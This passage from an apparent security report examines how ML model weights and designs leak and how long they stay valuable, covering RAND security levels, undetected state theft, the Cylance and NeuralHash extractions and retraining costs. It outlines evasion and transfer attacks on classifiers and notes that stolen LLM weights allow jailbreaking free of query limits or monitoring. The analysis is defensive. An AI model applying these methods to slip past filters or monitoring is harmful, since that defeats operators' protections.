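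These levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much less about the top two. Some believed level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limiting how fast data can leave is worthwhile.

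A limit on transfer speed may work well for a large language model, but the operator of a small image filter can't count on it. RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy 2 terabytes, which gives the company time to notice. An image filter with 25 million weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, which a thief could copy at the same speed in under two minutes. It also fits on a memory stick.

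It is harder to tell which level companies have reached. By 2024 several had published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these didn't yet contain concrete plans for the security measures. In 2026 RAND estimated, without an audit, that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the practices in the lower levels of a similar scheme for protecting designs.

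### Why known leaks don't give a rate

Counting known leaks does not show how often secrecy fails, because kept secrets and unnoticed thefts leave no record. Suppose that there are 100 hidden models and the public knows of two leaks. Thieves have taken two models if every theft comes to light, but probably about 40 if only one theft in twenty does.

Many thefts probably stay hidden. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable groups typically operate for years before anyone discovers them. A company that finds no trace of an intruder therefore can't conclude that there wasn't one, especially if the intruder only copied files.

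The known cases are also an unusual sample. Skylight Cyber and AsuharietYgvar published what they found, whereas a criminal who took the same products apart would have kept quiet so that the attack kept working. Leaks through shipped products may look more common than leaks from servers partly because researchers can legally buy a product and talk about it. The cases prove that each route is possible, but not how likely the operator of a hosted filter is to lose its weights this year. The two shipped models do show that encryption and hidden interfaces won't keep a curious owner out for long.

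### What a description gives away

Designs are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people need to know the design than need access to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways these can leak, some of which take only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its main advice is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels of protection, this means restricting travel, remote work and ordinary research.

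A leaked design usually helps an evasion attacker much less than leaked weights. An attacker who learns that the image filter is a ResNet-50 with adversarial training can choose a better surrogate, but he still needs transfer or queries. Fenaux and colleagues found that even knowing whether a model is defended helps him very little. An attacker with the weights needs neither transfer nor queries. He may also be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, while a description of the architecture doesn't reveal the weights.

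Apple described NeuralHash's design in a technical summary, including its use of a neural network and how it turned the network's output into bits. The reported collision came hours after AsuharietYgvar published details of the extracted model. The description had been public for only two weeks by then, so this is weak evidence that nobody could have found a collision from the description alone.

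A description of a program can also help someone who has a copy understand its code. The Skylight researchers read Cylance's patent filings and looked for the same terms in the program's code. One source called the engine an "ensemble", a group of models, and the researchers found a component named EnsembleReader that loaded the encrypted model.

Exposing a defense's design does the most damage when secrecy is all that protects the system, as with a fixed vector added to every answer or a fixed table for replacing pixel values. An operator who relies on such a defense has good reason to worry that an engineer will reveal it. Disclosure does much less harm if the filter has already survived tests by people who knew its design.

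### How long a secret has to last

If an operator can replace a secret, it only has to stay secret until then. Suppose an operator retrains an image filter every six months, and a thief steals the weights unnoticed at a random moment. The thief has three months on average before the stolen weights are out of date. With quarterly retraining, the average falls to six weeks.

The cost of replacement varies enormously, and so does what the thief has left afterwards:

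| Stolen secret | What replacement takes | What the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Well under a second | Any old messages he intercepted |
| Small robust image classifier | About a month on one graphics processor | Adversarial examples, many of which may still work |
| Cylance's antivirus model | Three days for the first patch | The knowledge that harmless text can sway the model |
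| GPT-4 | A reported $78 million and thousands of processor-years | A working copy |
| Gemini Ultra | A reported sum of nearly $200 million | A working copy |

The amounts for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra are estimates of training costs cited by RAND. If GPT-4 took 5,000 processor-years, a company with 10,000 processors would need six months to train it again. Most companies' classifiers cost far less to train. Raff and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model costs up to $100,000. If a robust version takes 100 times as much computation, it would cost $10 million at the top of that range, and retraining it every quarter would cost $40 million a year.

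The operator may get little for this money, because the stolen filter can still serve as a surrogate for its replacement. If the new filter did as badly as the undefended CIFAR-10 models in Fenaux and colleagues' transfer tests, about 770 of every 1,000 pictures the thief prepared on the stolen weights would still get through. Raff and colleagues, however, expect retraining to make many attacks fail. How well an attack still works depends on how much the new model differs from the old one.

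The aftermath of Cylance's patch suggests that an insight can outlast the attack built on it. The company added checks for tampering, strengthened the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed others. It also expected the researchers' method to work on other companies' products. On 7 September, seven weeks after the patch, Skylight Cyber reported that the original trick still worked on the home edition, and that text from other games, such as Fortnite, worked just as well. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers couldn't check this.

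Frequent retraining also conflicted with how Cylance sold its product. One selling point was that customers didn't need constant updates, because the model could recognise malicious programs that didn't exist when it was trained. In a test that Cylance commissioned, a 2015 version detected programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the company retrained its models only about every six months. The longer a model stays useful without changes, the longer an attacker can use what he learns about it. When the operator ships the model to customers, the attacker gets each new version as soon as everyone else does and can repeat his analysis with tools he has already built.

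Retraining a large language model may spoil some of the jailbreaks that an attacker developed on the stolen weights, but he can still run the stolen model without query limits or monitoring. RAND estimated the computing cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per 1,000 tokens, or under $5 for 750,000 words. The weights therefore have to stay secret for as long as the model can do something valuable or dangerous that freely available models can't, however often the company releases a new one.
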